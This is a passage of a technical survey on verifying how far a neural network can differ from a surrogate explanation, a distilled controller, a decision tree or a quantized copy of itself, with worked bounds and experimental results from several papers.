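Suppose the surrogate is within 0.05 of the model everywhere in the region, and its maximum deviation from the rule is 0.2. By the *triangle inequality*, the model deviates from the rule by at most 0.25 at any input, and by at least 0.15 at the input where the surrogate deviates by 0.2. The model's maximum deviation therefore lies between 0.15 and 0.25. That input is a witness for the lower limit, and running the model on it may raise that limit.

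The inequality fails for squared differences, which many fidelity scores use. Gaps of 0.05 and 0.2 in the same direction add up to 0.25, whose square is 0.0625, but their separate squares add up to only 0.0425. We therefore have to take the square root of a limit on squared error before using it in the inequality.

Wei and colleagues described this approach in 2022. Its main difficulty is that 0.05 has to be a *uniform bound*, one that holds at every input, and they knew of no explanation method that guaranteed one. They also warned that finding such a bound might be no easier than the original problem, because it is also a maximum deviation between the complex model and a simpler one, with the surrogate g in place of f₀. The networks that encode logic puzzles show that finding it can be hard even when g is a constant.

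Using a surrogate is still worthwhile for comparing one model with many rules, because the gap between model and surrogate needs to be bounded only once. Each new rule then requires only a comparison with the surrogate. Wei and colleagues also suggest training the surrogate by quantile regression, which targets a high quantile instead of the average, but they leave open whether this would give even an approximate guarantee.

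### Ecertify: the largest trustworthy cube

A more modest goal is to find how far from the explained input a user can trust the surrogate. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents Ecertify, a method that looks for the largest cube around the input in which fidelity stays above a threshold. The paper defines fidelity as 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|, so its usual threshold of 0.75 allows a difference of 0.25. Ecertify needs only black-box access to the model.

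Ecertify tests a series of cubes, with up to Q queries each. If it finds no violation, it tries a larger cube. If it finds one, it uses the violating input's coordinates to limit the width and tries a smaller cube. Each test covers only the space outside the largest cube that has passed. In the experiments, the search stopped after at most ten tests.

There are three strategies for choosing the queries. With Q = 1,000, they work as follows:

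- *Uniform* sampling draws all 1,000 inputs at random from the space under test.
- *Uniform incremental* sampling takes nine steps of about 100 queries each. It picks random centres and samples around them, starting with 50 queries around each of 2 centres, then 25 around each of 4, and so on.
- *Adaptive incremental* sampling also starts from random centres, but concentrates on those where fidelity looks worst. From 16 centres, it makes one query near each, then three near each of the worst 8, six near each of the worst 4, and twelve near each of the worst 2.

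The probability bound for uniform sampling follows from the same reasoning as the sample-size formula. Let F be the share of the tested space where fidelity is within ε of its true minimum. All Q inputs miss this part with probability at most e^(−QF), so the lowest fidelity in the sample is within ε of the true minimum with probability at least

> 1 − e^(−QF).

For Q = 1,000 and F = 1%, this is 99.995%. If F is one in a million, it is only 0.1%. The bounds for the other strategies have the same form, but F then refers to samples around the most useful centre and can be much larger if a centre falls near the worst input.

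Nobody knows F in advance, because it depends on the minimum the search is meant to find. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it by fitting a smooth distribution to the sampled fidelities, using either the lowest sampled value or the threshold in place of the true minimum. If every sample misses a narrow area of low fidelity, this estimate will probably miss it too. They also give a bound from extreme value theory that doesn't need F, but it holds only in the limit of many samples.

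These two bounds can differ greatly. In a synthetic test, the model near the explained input was the sum of its d features and the surrogate was 0.75 times that sum, so the widest faithful cube had a half-width of 1/d. With 10,000 features and 10,000 uniform queries per test, the estimate based on F gave a probability of 1.000, while extreme value theory gave 0.07. With ε = 0.01, an input counts as near the minimum only if its features average at least 96% of their largest possible value, all in the same direction. The true F is therefore extremely small, and the formula guarantees almost nothing when it uses that value.

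The reported half-widths were nevertheless accurate, at 0.000089 to 0.000094 against a true value of 0.0001. Sampling can't explain this accuracy. In a cube ten times too wide, the worst corner violates the threshold badly, but at a random point the positive and negative features nearly cancel. Their sum would have to be about 17 standard deviations from zero to violate the threshold, so random sampling would practically never reject the cube. The three strategies took between 5 seconds and 2 minutes, while a general-purpose black-box optimiser took 73 minutes.

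The accuracy probably comes from the rule for shrinking the cube. After finding a violation, Ecertify sets the new limit using that input's smallest coordinate outside the cube that already passed. Among 10,000 random coordinates, the smallest is usually tiny. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the mean or the largest such coordinate instead, all three strategies overestimated the width in high dimensions.

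They also tested Ecertify on two image datasets and two tabular ones, where the true widths are unknown. LIME's cubes were usually wider than SHAP's. SHAP typically matches the model exactly at the explained input, but LIME, though somewhat less accurate there, fits better nearby. For one credit applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the applicant's own data, so there was no cube to report.

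An explanation could be reused for other inputs in its cube. On the credit data, this saved about 80% of the queries LIME would otherwise need. However, the researchers counted an applicant as covered even if only the top 60% of their features, as ranked by LIME, fell within the cube's limits. When they required the top 80%, the cubes covered almost no other applicants. Most of the savings therefore came from applicants outside the tested cubes, although the explanations' fidelity for these applicants was mostly above the threshold when the researchers checked it.

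A known Lipschitz constant gives a true certified bound without queries. Suppose the surrogate is linear and matches the model at the explained input. If the model's constant is 3 and the surrogate's is 2, their difference grows by at most 5 per unit of distance from that input, so it stays within 0.25 up to a distance of 0.05. Ecertify can start from this region and search outwards.

### Guarantee regions: a box with its own limits for each feature

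A cube extends equally in every direction, so it can't grow further once the surrogate stops being faithful in one of them. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) instead uses a box with separate limits for each feature, such as ages 30 to 45 and incomes from $20,000 to $60,000. The surrogate is faithful at an input if it differs from the model by less than ε. The goal is to find the largest box around the explained input in which, with 99% confidence, the surrogate is faithful on at least 99% of the volume.

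The algorithm builds the box up from single features:

1. For each feature, it finds a wide interval on which the surrogate is faithful while all other features keep their original values.
2. It combines these features into larger groups, adding one feature at a time and searching only within the limits found so far.
3. In each search, it samples points, labels them faithful or unfaithful, and looks for a box with as many faithful points and no unfaithful ones.
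4. It then draws new random points from this box. If all of them are faithful, it accepts the box. If not, it adds the failures to the unfaithful points and searches again.

The sample-size formula gives 459 points for a single test at these levels. Because the algorithm tests repeatedly, it makes later tests stricter to keep the total probability of error at 1% or less. It also adds features gradually, because with many features any sample of practical size leaves huge gaps, and a search over all the features at once usually finds a box in which the surrogate is almost never faithful.

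The algorithm assumes *nestedness*, which means that the best box for a group of features lies inside the best box for any smaller group. When this assumption fails, the algorithm may return a smaller box than necessary, but the final test is still valid.

Havasi and colleagues prove that any algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly largest box can need a number of queries that grows with the number of ways to choose half of the features, which is 252 for 10 features and about 155 million for 30. For each choice, there may be an extra faithful area that can be detected only by querying an input with exactly those features raised, so each query can rule out at most one such area.

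They tested the method on five small datasets with 4 to 30 features, using random forests as the complex models. On the 30-feature cancer data with linear surrogates, the typical box had a volume of 10^20.9, compared with 10^6.2 for a simpler method that expands a box step by step. Each side was therefore about three times as long on average. The new method used 245,000 queries, compared with 1.7 million for the simpler one. On artificial data with ten features, its boxes contained 53% of the points in the input's own cluster, compared with 14% for the simpler method. When a neural network replaced the forest, these figures fell to 32% and 9%.

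Another experiment tested whether the boxes could expose a misleading explanation. The surrogate gave no weight to a chosen feature, which one model ignored and the other used. On all five datasets, the box was typically much narrower along that feature for the model that used it. A narrow box doesn't prove that an explanation is misleading, though, because the algorithm sometimes fails to find a large box when one exists.

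### What the two guarantees allow

| | Ecertify | Guarantee regions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Cube centred on the input | Box with separate limits for each feature |
| Main claim | The lowest sampled fidelity is probably close to the true minimum | At least 99% of the box's volume is faithful, with 99% confidence |
| Unknown quantity in the claim | The share of near-worst inputs, F | None |
| Limit on the deviation elsewhere | Within ε of the sampled worst case, if the claim holds | None |

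Ecertify's claim would be more useful because it concerns the worst case, but the user can't check the probability attached to it. With uniform sampling, Ecertify also supports a claim like that of Havasi and colleagues. If it makes 1,000 queries in each of ten tests, the sample-size formula gives 99% confidence that the surrogate is faithful on at least 99.3% of the reported cube.

If the surrogate is within 0.05 of the model on 99% of a box's volume and within 0.2 of a trusted rule everywhere in the box, then by the triangle inequality the model is within 0.25 of the rule on at least 99% of the volume. But when Havasi and colleagues tested box size, they counted the surrogate as faithful whenever it chose the same class as the model, even if the two confidences were far apart. Boxes found that way don't guarantee that the surrogate is within 0.05 of the model.

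Both methods sample the space evenly, so neither rules out the attack by Slack and colleagues. If real records fill less than 1% of a box, the surrogate can be wrong about all of them and the box can still meet its guarantee. A user who worries about this should also compare the surrogate with the model on real records inside the box.

### Uniform and verified fidelity

Uniform bounds on fidelity are now available for some tree ensembles, for small networks or small regions, and for finite sets of inputs. They are not yet available for a readable surrogate of a large network over a wide region.

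For tree ensembles, the explanation can match the model exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes "born-again trees", single trees that give the same prediction as an ensemble at every input. An algorithm finds the smallest such tree by working through the regions into which the ensemble divides the input space, but this search is NP-hard. The smallest exact tree may also be too large to read. For example, twenty one-split trees on different yes-or-no features can produce more than a million different scores, and a single tree that reproduces them needs a leaf for each.

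For neural networks with few inputs, ordinary verifiers can already compute the bound on worst-case disagreement that Wei and colleagues found missing. For example, checking a network against an eight-leaf tree means bounding the network's output on eight boxes, one per leaf. The competition benchmark LinearizeNN, which several tools solve completely, is also a uniform fidelity check because it compares an aircraft controller with a linear model.

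*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* builds such checks into the search for an explanation, here a circuit inside the network. The method starts from the full network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if α,β-CROWN can still prove that the circuit's outputs stay within a tolerance of the network's. In the experiments on image classifiers, circuits chosen by sampling stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

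The remaining components still need values from the removed ones, so the method replaces those values with constants. A separate guarantee covers every combination of values the removed components could take as the input varies over a region. The final circuit may not be the smallest possible. In one six-part example, removing any single part of a three-part circuit breaks it, although one part alone would have been enough. A circuit is still a neural network, so comparing it with a trusted rule may remain difficult.

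*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces a circuit with a short, readable symbolic program. A logic solver searches a fixed set of inputs for one where the program and the circuit give different answers. If there is none, the two are equivalent on that set. For circuits that are too hard to translate for the solver, the method puts a simpler surrogate between the circuit and the program. It checks that the surrogate matches the circuit on every input in a finite set, then proves that the program matches the surrogate. Both gaps are zero, so by the triangle inequality the program also matches the circuit on that set. The direct proofs assume exact arithmetic, and separate tests compare the translated circuit with the running software.

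Other recent guarantees for explanations don't bound a surrogate's worst error. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses verifiers to find a set of features that fixes a network's decision no matter how the other features vary within a small neighbourhood, but this proof concerns only the network. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) uses statistical certificates to identify the conditions under which explanations stay faithful and stable. It also constructs two models that no certificate of accuracy, calibration or coverage can distinguish, although a certificate for their explanations can.

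## Checking distilled policies and learned controllers

Engineers often train a small network or tree to imitate a trusted controller that is too slow or too large for the device it has to run on. The result is a *distilled policy* (a policy is any rule that chooses an action for each state). Unlike a surrogate, which only has to describe what another model does, a controller takes actions that change its next input. A small maximum deviation shows that the two controllers would act almost alike in the same state, but they reach different states once their actions differ.

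### How errors build up over time

Suppose both controllers start in the same state. Let e be the most the next state can change when the learned controller replaces the reference for one step. If changing the control by 1 moves the next state by at most λ, then e is at most λ times the maximum deviation M. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the *closed loop*, meaning the system controlled by the reference, so that two copies whose states are d apart are at most L·d apart one step later.

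Let dₜ be the gap between the learned controller's state and the reference's state after t steps. In the next step, the existing gap becomes at most L·dₜ, and the learned controller's different action adds at most e:

> dₜ₊₁ ≤ L·dₜ + e.

The gap starts at zero, so it is at most e after one step and e + L·e after two. After T steps,

> d_T ≤ e·(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = e·(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

When L is exactly 1, the sum is e·T. For e = 0.01 the bound takes these values:

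| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.0995 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

With L below 1, the gap never exceeds e/(1 − L), here 0.1, because the loop shrinks old errors as new ones are added. With L above 1, an error too small to notice in one step can grow enough to ruin the result within a minute of operation. The bound can't be tightened without more information, because some systems reach it. If the reference's loop multiplies the state by 1.1 at each step and the learned controller always adds 0.01, the gap after 50 steps equals the bound, about 11.6. In practice, errors often point in different directions and partly cancel.

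The bound on e has to hold at the states the learned controller reaches, which the reference might never visit. It is enough for the bound to hold at every state within d_T of the reference's path, since the learned controller can't get further away than that in T steps. L must also be finite, which rules out a reference that switches abruptly between actions such as "left" and "right".

### Model predictive control as the reference

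The reference in most of this research is *model predictive control* (MPC). At every step, an MPC controller measures the state, uses a model of the system to predict the effects of its next N actions, and picks the sequence that minimizes a chosen objective while respecting all limits, such as a maximum voltage. It carries out only the first action, then repeats the process. Under standard conditions, engineers can prove that such a controller brings the system to its target without breaking a limit.

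Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, simulated a chemical reactor that needs a new action every 0.1 seconds. Their model predictive controller took 0.71 seconds on average to plan each action, while the network they trained to imitate it took 0.003 seconds.

If the model is linear and the cost is quadratic, the best action is a piecewise linear function of the state, so engineers can compute all the pieces in advance, though there may be too many. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, counted 2,235 pieces for a small system of masses and springs, and 9,161 after adding a second control input. For four other systems, they stopped the computation after an hour.

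### Encoding the planner and the network together

To compute the maximum deviation, a solver needs a description of the MPC controller's action in every state. Instead of a list of the controller's pieces, it can use the planner's *optimality conditions*, a set of equations and inequalities that only the best plan satisfies.

As an example, take a controller that would like to set its control u equal to the state x but can't go above 1. It minimises ½(u − x)² subject to u ≤ 1. The conditions introduce a multiplier m, which measures how hard the limit pushes back:

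> u − x + m = 0, with m ≥ 0 and u ≤ 1, and either m = 0 or u = 1.

Only the "either … or" condition isn't linear. A variable b that must be 0 or 1 encodes it, as for an unstable neuron, through the constraints m ≤ B·b and 1 − u ≤ B·(1 − b), where B is a sufficiently large constant. If b = 0, the multiplier m is zero and u = x, which is possible only when x is at most 1. If b = 1, then u = 1 and m = x − 1, which is possible only when x is at least 1. The conditions therefore describe min(x, 1) exactly.

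Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.9) for x between 0 and 2. We add its neurons to the same problem, with the same x, and the solver maximises the difference between the two controls. The largest difference is 0.1, which occurs at every x from 1 to 2. This small problem needs two binary variables, one for the limit and one for the network's only unstable neuron. A real problem needs a binary variable for every limit at every planned step, so a longer plan makes the search slower even if the network stays the same.

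Schwan, Jones and Kuhn built this encoding into an open-source toolbox (*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, 2022). The method requires a linear model and a convex quadratic cost. If the model is nonlinear, the optimality conditions are too, and a plan can satisfy them without being the best one.

### From a bounded error to stability

Engineers can design an MPC controller to keep a system within its limits and settle it near its target even if every control is off by up to η. The learned controller's action differs from the reference's by at most the maximum deviation M. If M is at most η, the learned controller is equivalent to the reference under a disturbance that the reference already tolerates, so the reference's guarantee applies to the learned controller too. Under this guarantee, the state also stays inside the region where the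 reference can find a valid plan. If the bound on M covers that region, the learned controller never encounters a state for which its deviation hasn't been checked.

The reference gets this tolerance by planning with stricter limits than the real ones. Hertneck and colleagues tighten the limits more for later steps of the plan, and the tightening follows the accumulation formula above with L at about 0.996. In their reactor, the real limit on each state variable is ±0.2, and the planning limit is about ±0.145 by the end of the 180-step plan.

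Schwan and colleagues applied the argument to a power converter with two state variables (current and voltage) and one control, the fraction of time a switch is on. They designed the reference to tolerate disturbances of up to 0.1 and trained a network with two layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 of the reference's actions. The solver found that the network deviates from the reference by at most 0.073, so the network keeps the system within its limits and brings it close to the target. Near the target, a simple linear controller with its own proof takes over.

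The network's errors use up part of the tolerance, though. In this example, the proof holds only if real disturbances to the control don't exceed 0.027, and the converter's own switching normally causes some disturbance. The proof also assumes that the linear model is accurate.

A deviation above the tolerance doesn't prove that a controller is unstable. Schwan and colleagues also imitated an MPC controller with no built-in tolerance, and the largest error was 0.24, nearly a quarter of the control's range. They still proved this imitation stable by using the predicted cost of the best plan, which measures how far the system has left to go. A solver searched for any state from which the learned action fails to reduce that cost and found none. However, this proves only that some area around the target is safe, and the part they could certify was small. They ran this controller on an inexpensive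 chip, which computed each action in under 28 millionths of a second.

### Reaching the target exactly

A constant bound on the error guarantees only that the system ends up near its target. If the reference controller multiplies the distance to the target by at most L = 0.9 at each step, and the learned action shifts the resulting state by at most e = 0.01, the state could stay up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1 away forever. Exact convergence requires an error that shrinks as the system approaches the target. If the shift is at most 0.05 times the current distance to the target, each step multiplies the distance by at most 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, so the distance goes to zero.

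Fabiani and Goulart therefore use two tests. If the maximum deviation is below one threshold, the system converges to a neighbourhood of the target. If the Lipschitz constant of the deviation near the target is also below a second threshold, the system converges to the target itself. They compute the deviation and its Lipschitz constant exactly, using integer programming. They tried the tests on six systems of two to four connected masses, with four to eight state variables and controls between −1 and 1:

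| System | Neurons | Maximum deviation (threshold) | Time | Lipschitz constant (threshold) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 41 | 0.002 (1.52) | 13 s | 0.17 (0.19) | 8 s |
| b | 42 | 0.007 (1.78) | 225 s | 0.02 (0.21) | 1 s |
| c | 73 | 0.283 (1) | 1,179 s | 1.49 (0.14) | 278 s |
| d | 62 | 0.009 (0.72) | 825 s | 0.04 (0.12) | 43 s |
| e | 62 | 0.007 (0.71) | 1,083 s | 0.001 (0.12) | 36 s |
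| f | 63 | 0.031 (0.47) | 2,126 s | 0.8 (0.1) | 1,371 s |

All six networks passed the first test and four passed the second. The first test isn't demanding here. In systems a and b, the threshold is larger than the largest permitted control, so a network that always outputs zero would pass. This is expected because the springs and dampers bring the masses to rest without control. The deviations are exact, but the thresholds are not fully proved because Fabiani and Goulart estimated some of the quantities behind them numerically.

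The second test can reject good controllers. Networks c and f failed it, yet in 1,000 simulated runs their average cost was within about 0.001% of the reference's. Schwan and colleagues found the same problem in a simple system with only a position and a speed. The two tests could prove exact convergence only if the maximum deviation was below 0.001, and none of their networks achieved this. Their direct check of the predicted cost proved most of the networks stable, including very small ones.

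When a network fails, the solver's answer includes the state with the largest error. Fabiani and Goulart suggest adding that state to the training data and retraining.

### How far the exact method goes

The networks in these tests have fewer than 100 neurons, except the converter's, which has slightly more. Schwan and colleagues found that solving time grew exponentially with the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. The number of state variables matters less. In Fabiani and Goulart's results, adding a second control input to system a raised the time from 13 to 225 seconds, while the difference between systems d and e was small.

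Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, tried to speed up the search by first computing tighter limits on each neuron's value. They used a system with four state variables and two controls, and trained 100 networks with six layers of 10 neurons and 100 with a single layer of 60. They looked for the maximum deviation from an MPC controller, and separately for how far the system could move in a given direction over four steps. These are the numbers of networks they solved within an hour each:

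| How they limited the neurons' values | Deviation, six layers | Deviation, one layer | Four steps, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ranges | 67 | 19 | 76 |
| Linear programs (tightest version) | 68 | 24 | 96 |
| Exact limits | 73 | 25 | 100 |

Tighter limits on the network helped only a little with the maximum deviation. Sosnin and Tsay suggest that most of the difficulty comes from encoding the MPC controller, which tighter network limits don't affect.

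They helped much more over four steps, where the MPC controller isn't part of the problem. The solver treats the repeated network and the system's motion as one very deep network, and overestimates grow through it much as control errors grow when L is above 1. The true range of states shrinks at each step because the controller works, but the computed range grows exponentially unless the limits are exact. Exact limits cut the average solving time for the six-layer networks from 996 seconds to 6, but took 1,126 seconds to compute. Computing them saves time overall if an engineer reuses them to check many directions. For a single direction, the linear programs were faster overall, taking about 85 seconds for the limits and 272 for the search.

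The single-layer and six-layer networks all had 60 neurons, but neither kind was easier for both questions. The solver found the maximum deviation for far more of the six-layer networks. Over four steps, every method solved all 100 single-layer networks, usually much faster than the six-layer ones. Schwan and colleagues recommend depth because deep networks can represent more complex functions with fewer neurons, while Teuber and colleagues recommend width for differential verification. The better shape depends on what an engineer wants to prove and by which method.

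### A faster bound from semidefinite programming

*Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks* (Drummond, Duncan and colleagues, 2022) avoids binary variables by giving up exactness. It describes each neuron by constraints that always hold, such as y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0 for y = ReLU(z). The MPC controller's best plan and every state in the chosen box satisfy similar constraints.

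The method multiplies each inequality by a weight and adds them up to get a quantity S that is never negative. It then looks for weights and for the smallest constants p and q such that

> S + |difference between the controls|² − p·‖x‖² − q ≤ 0

whatever values the variables take. Because S is at least zero, the squared difference is then at most p·‖x‖² + q. Finding the weights is a *semidefinite program*, a type of convex optimisation problem that computers can solve without splitting it into cases. The method also covers activations other than ReLU, such as tanh.

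Drummond and colleagues tested the method on a system with two state variables and one control, using networks with a single layer of 3 to 100 neurons. In every case q was zero, so the bound shrinks to zero at the target, as exact convergence requires. For small networks, the bounds were fairly close to the largest differences found by sampling, but they became looser as the networks grew. Drummond and colleagues don't report running times. Their MPC controller has limits only on its controls, which makes it simpler than those in the integer-programming studies. The method can also be used in reverse, to search for an MPC controller that stays close to a given network.

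### Validating a controller by sampling whole runs

Integer programming can't handle the reactor that Hertneck and colleagues studied, because its model is nonlinear. They used the same stability argument but replaced the proof that the deviation is small with a statistical test.

Each test covered a complete run instead of a single state, because a run passes through many states. If 0.1% of states have too large an error, a run through 100 unrelated states would hit at least one of them almost 10% of the time. Each run started at a random state and continued until the reactor was close enough to its target for a simple controller to take over. A run passed if the network's control stayed within 0.0051 of the reference's control at every step, a tolerance of about 0.25% of the control's range. An earlier way of building tolerance into the reference would have allowed only 10⁻⁴¹, which no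 trained network could achieve.

Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error at 0.87 percentage points with 99% confidence. So, with 99% confidence, the network keeps the reactor stable and within its limits from at least 99% of uniformly drawn starting states. An exact binomial calculation from the same runs would raise that share to about 99.8% at the same confidence level.

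The test doesn't identify the remaining starting states. About 45 runs failed, each with a deviation above the tolerance, so the maximum deviation is certainly too large for the stability argument to cover the whole region. Those runs may still have ended safely, because the tolerance is conservative.

The whole procedure took about 500 hours. Schwan and colleagues cite this figure to argue that statistical verification scales badly, but it includes collecting the training data. That required about 1.6 million actions from the reference, which would take over 300 hours at 0.71 seconds each. They also compare a nonlinear reactor with linear systems, the only kind their own method can handle.

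### Distilling a policy into a tree

Games and many other tasks have a few discrete actions instead of a continuous control, so the accumulation formula doesn't apply. How often two policies choose the same action is a poor guide to how similarly they perform. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows this with a corridor example. In a version with specific numbers, positions run from −9 to 9 and the player starts at 0. Stepping down at −8 earns 30 points, and reaching 9 earns 29.5. The reference policy walks left and steps down at −8. A policy that always goes left agrees with the reference everywhere except at −8 but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns 29.5.

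Their method, VIPER, distils a neural network into a decision tree while taking this into account:

1. Play the game with the current policy (the network itself in the first round) and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the network which action it would take in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
3. Draw a new training set from the data, favouring states where the worst action would cost far more than the best one.
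4. Train a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

From the second round on, the data come from the tree's own mistakes, so the tree learns what to do in states the network would never have reached. Step 3 weights its training toward critical moments, such as when a ball is about to pass the paddle. If a policy errs at a fixed rate and any error can forfeit all later rewards, the total loss can grow with the square of the game's length T. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with their weighting, the loss grows only in proportion to T if the policy is accurate in critical states.

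That theorem covers a version of the method for policies that are easier to optimise than trees. Tree training has no such guarantee, so there is no proof that a VIPER tree matches its network, either on average or in the worst case. The guarantees come from verifying the tree after training, and they concern its behaviour in the game.

In a simplified version of Pong, the distilled tree had 31 nodes and a perfect score in 50 test games. The researchers then tried to prove that it never loses. They encoded the tree and up to 40 steps of the ball's motion, and used a logic solver to search for a start in the upper half of the screen from which the ball doesn't return there. The solver found one near the edge of the screen. When the ball starts there, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss it. The original network didn't have this fault, though it may have others that nobody has found.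 After the researchers either added one node to the tree or lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

A controller with a perfect test score can also have other weaknesses. When balancing a pole on a cart, both the network and the tree kept the pole up in every test, but neither was stable, because neither settled at the upright position. Proving stability required distilling a new tree from a different controller, and the proof holds only for an approximate model of the motion, in a small area around the target.

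For the original Atari version of Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for an older method that treats all states alike. Checking how far one state could change before the tree chose a different action took under 3 seconds. The same check on a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four states and timed out after an hour on a fifth. VIPER's trees are larger than necessary for the performance they achieve, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

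### Replacing an aircraft's lookup table

The best-known distilled policy in this field is a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The system they imitate, ACAS Xu, tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes close. In each situation, it scores every possible instruction and chooses the one with the highest score. The table of scores takes up more than 2 gigabytes (*Reluplex*, 2017), so researchers trained much smaller networks to reproduce it. A wrong instruction could turn the aircraft towards the other one (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026).

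Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. If those were random and none failed, they would show with 99% confidence only that the failure rate is at most about three in a million. *Reluplex* therefore argues for proofs about the networks themselves.

Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid design in 2021 that needs such proofs for only part of the input space. It divides the space into boxes and tries to verify, for each box, that the network agrees with the table. The aircraft uses the network in boxes where verification succeeds and keeps using the table entries in the rest. If verification failed on 5% of the boxes, and the entries for each box took up the same amount of storage, about 100 megabytes of the table would remain.

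With this design, when the bounds are too loose to settle a box, the aircraft has to store more of the table, but it doesn't become less safe. The design also prevents errors from accumulating if agreement means giving the same instruction in the same situation, because the aircraft then flies exactly as it would with the table. A looser condition, such as requiring an instruction that the table gives somewhere in the same box, is easier to verify. But it lets the aircraft leave the path it would fly with the table near the borders between instructions, and small departures can add up.

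Ruling out collisions requires analysing the networks and the motion of both aircraft together. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) does this by tracing backwards from dangerous states to the situations that lead to them, and concludes that the networks made from an early version of the system are unsafe.

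## Checking compressed, retrained and updated models

The networks that replaced the ACAS Xu table have only the task in common with it. Most updates keep much more of the old model, and what they keep determines which methods can bound the change in output.

### Kinds of update

An engineer may store a model's numbers less precisely, remove parts of the model, rewrite its code to run faster, train it further on new data, or replace it with a model trained from scratch. In each case, the old model is the reference.

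| Update | What the new model keeps | Ways to bound the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reimplementation (new code) | The weights and the mathematical function | Prove that matching steps compute the same thing, then bound the rounding errors |
| Quantization (coarser numbers) | Every layer and neuron, with slightly different weights | Track the difference layer by layer, or search exactly if the network is small |
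| Pruning (removed neurons or connections) | The remaining weights, unless someone retrains them | Track the difference, with zeros in place of the missing parts |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | The architecture, and often similar weights | Track the difference while the weights stay close |
| Training afresh | Sometimes only the task | Search both models exactly if they are small, otherwise bound them separately or sample |

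*Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) points out that quantization by rounding moves each weight by at most half the step between neighbouring values. If a neuron has 100 inputs between 0 and 1, rounding its weights with a step of 1/64 changes its sum by at most 0.78. With a step of 1/4, the change can reach 12.5, although in practice many of the errors cancel.

Fine-tuning has no such limit, because a long training run can move a weight any distance. Anyone who has both sets of weights can measure how far they moved before choosing a method. VeryDiff's proofs for pruned and retrained networks suggest that difference tracking still works after moderate retraining. For decision trees, the kind of update hardly matters, since comparing leaf by leaf takes no longer for a completely new tree than for an edited one of the same size.

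### Bounds on quantization error

Quantization stores each number as a small integer. With Q bits in total, F of them for the fraction, a value x becomes

> clamp(round(2^F · x), lowest integer, highest integer),

and dividing by 2^F gives the number it stands for. The clamp replaces anything outside the permitted range with the nearest end of that range. With four bits, two of them for the fraction, a weight can only be a multiple of 0.25 between −2 and 1.75. A weight of 0.6 becomes 0.5. A weight of 3 becomes 1.75, so clamping can move a weight much further than half a step.

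ReluDiff can bound the effect of rounding a network's weights, but many chips also round the output of every neuron. An earlier method for that case, based on semidefinite programming, could handle only tiny networks, with one input and ten neurons per layer. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) introduced a complete method that works on much larger ones. In a small example from the paper, rounding only the weights changes the output by at most 0.044, and rounding the neurons' outputs as well raises that maximum to 0.067.

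QEBVerif first tracks the difference layer by layer, as ReluDiff does, and adds the new rounding errors at each layer. For example, a neuron might have one input x between 0 and 1 and a weight of 0.6 that becomes 0.5. Before the output is rounded, the quantized value minus the original is −0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0. Rounding to a multiple of 0.25 can shift it by up to 0.125 in either direction, so the difference lies between −0.225 and 0.125, though the true range is about −0.2 to 0.1. The clamp needs separate treatment because a neuron that should output 5 may be capped at 3.75. A quantized neuron therefore has six possible states instead of three, and a pair of matching neurons has 18 combinations instead of nine.

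If these bounds are too loose, the tool encodes both networks as one integer program and solves it with Gurobi. The tool checks only the score of the class that the original network predicts, so a proof does not guarantee that both networks predict the same class.

Zhang and colleagues tested the first stage on networks that read handwritten digits. Every pixel could vary by three grey levels, and they tried tolerances from 1 to 8 on the score, which made 150 tasks for each network and precision:

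| Hidden layers | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, 4 bits | Proved at 4 bits | Proved at 6 bits | Proved at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 96.92% | 96.38% | 88 | 130 | 136 |
| 2 of 100 | 97.07% | 96.01% | 49 | 88 | 108 |
| 3 of 100 | 96.71% | 95.53% | 1 | 70 | 86 |
| 2 of 512 | 97.36% | 96.69% | 35 | 102 | 128 |
| 4 of 1,024 | 97.97% | 97.71% | 1 | 22 | 27 |

Using four-bit numbers reduced the largest network's accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, yet the analysis proved just one of its 150 tasks. The network's true deviations may still be small. Depth hindered the analysis more than size did. The network with 1,024 neurons in two layers was easier to analyse than the one with 300 neurons in three.

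Tracking the difference can also do worse than subtracting separate ranges when the numbers are very coarse. On a four-bit collision-avoidance network, the more careful version of the analysis that keeps formulas in the inputs proved nothing, while subtracting separate ranges proved 15 of 25 tasks on the smallest region. Rounding errors in the formulas grew from layer to layer, but the clamp kept the quantized network's separate ranges small.

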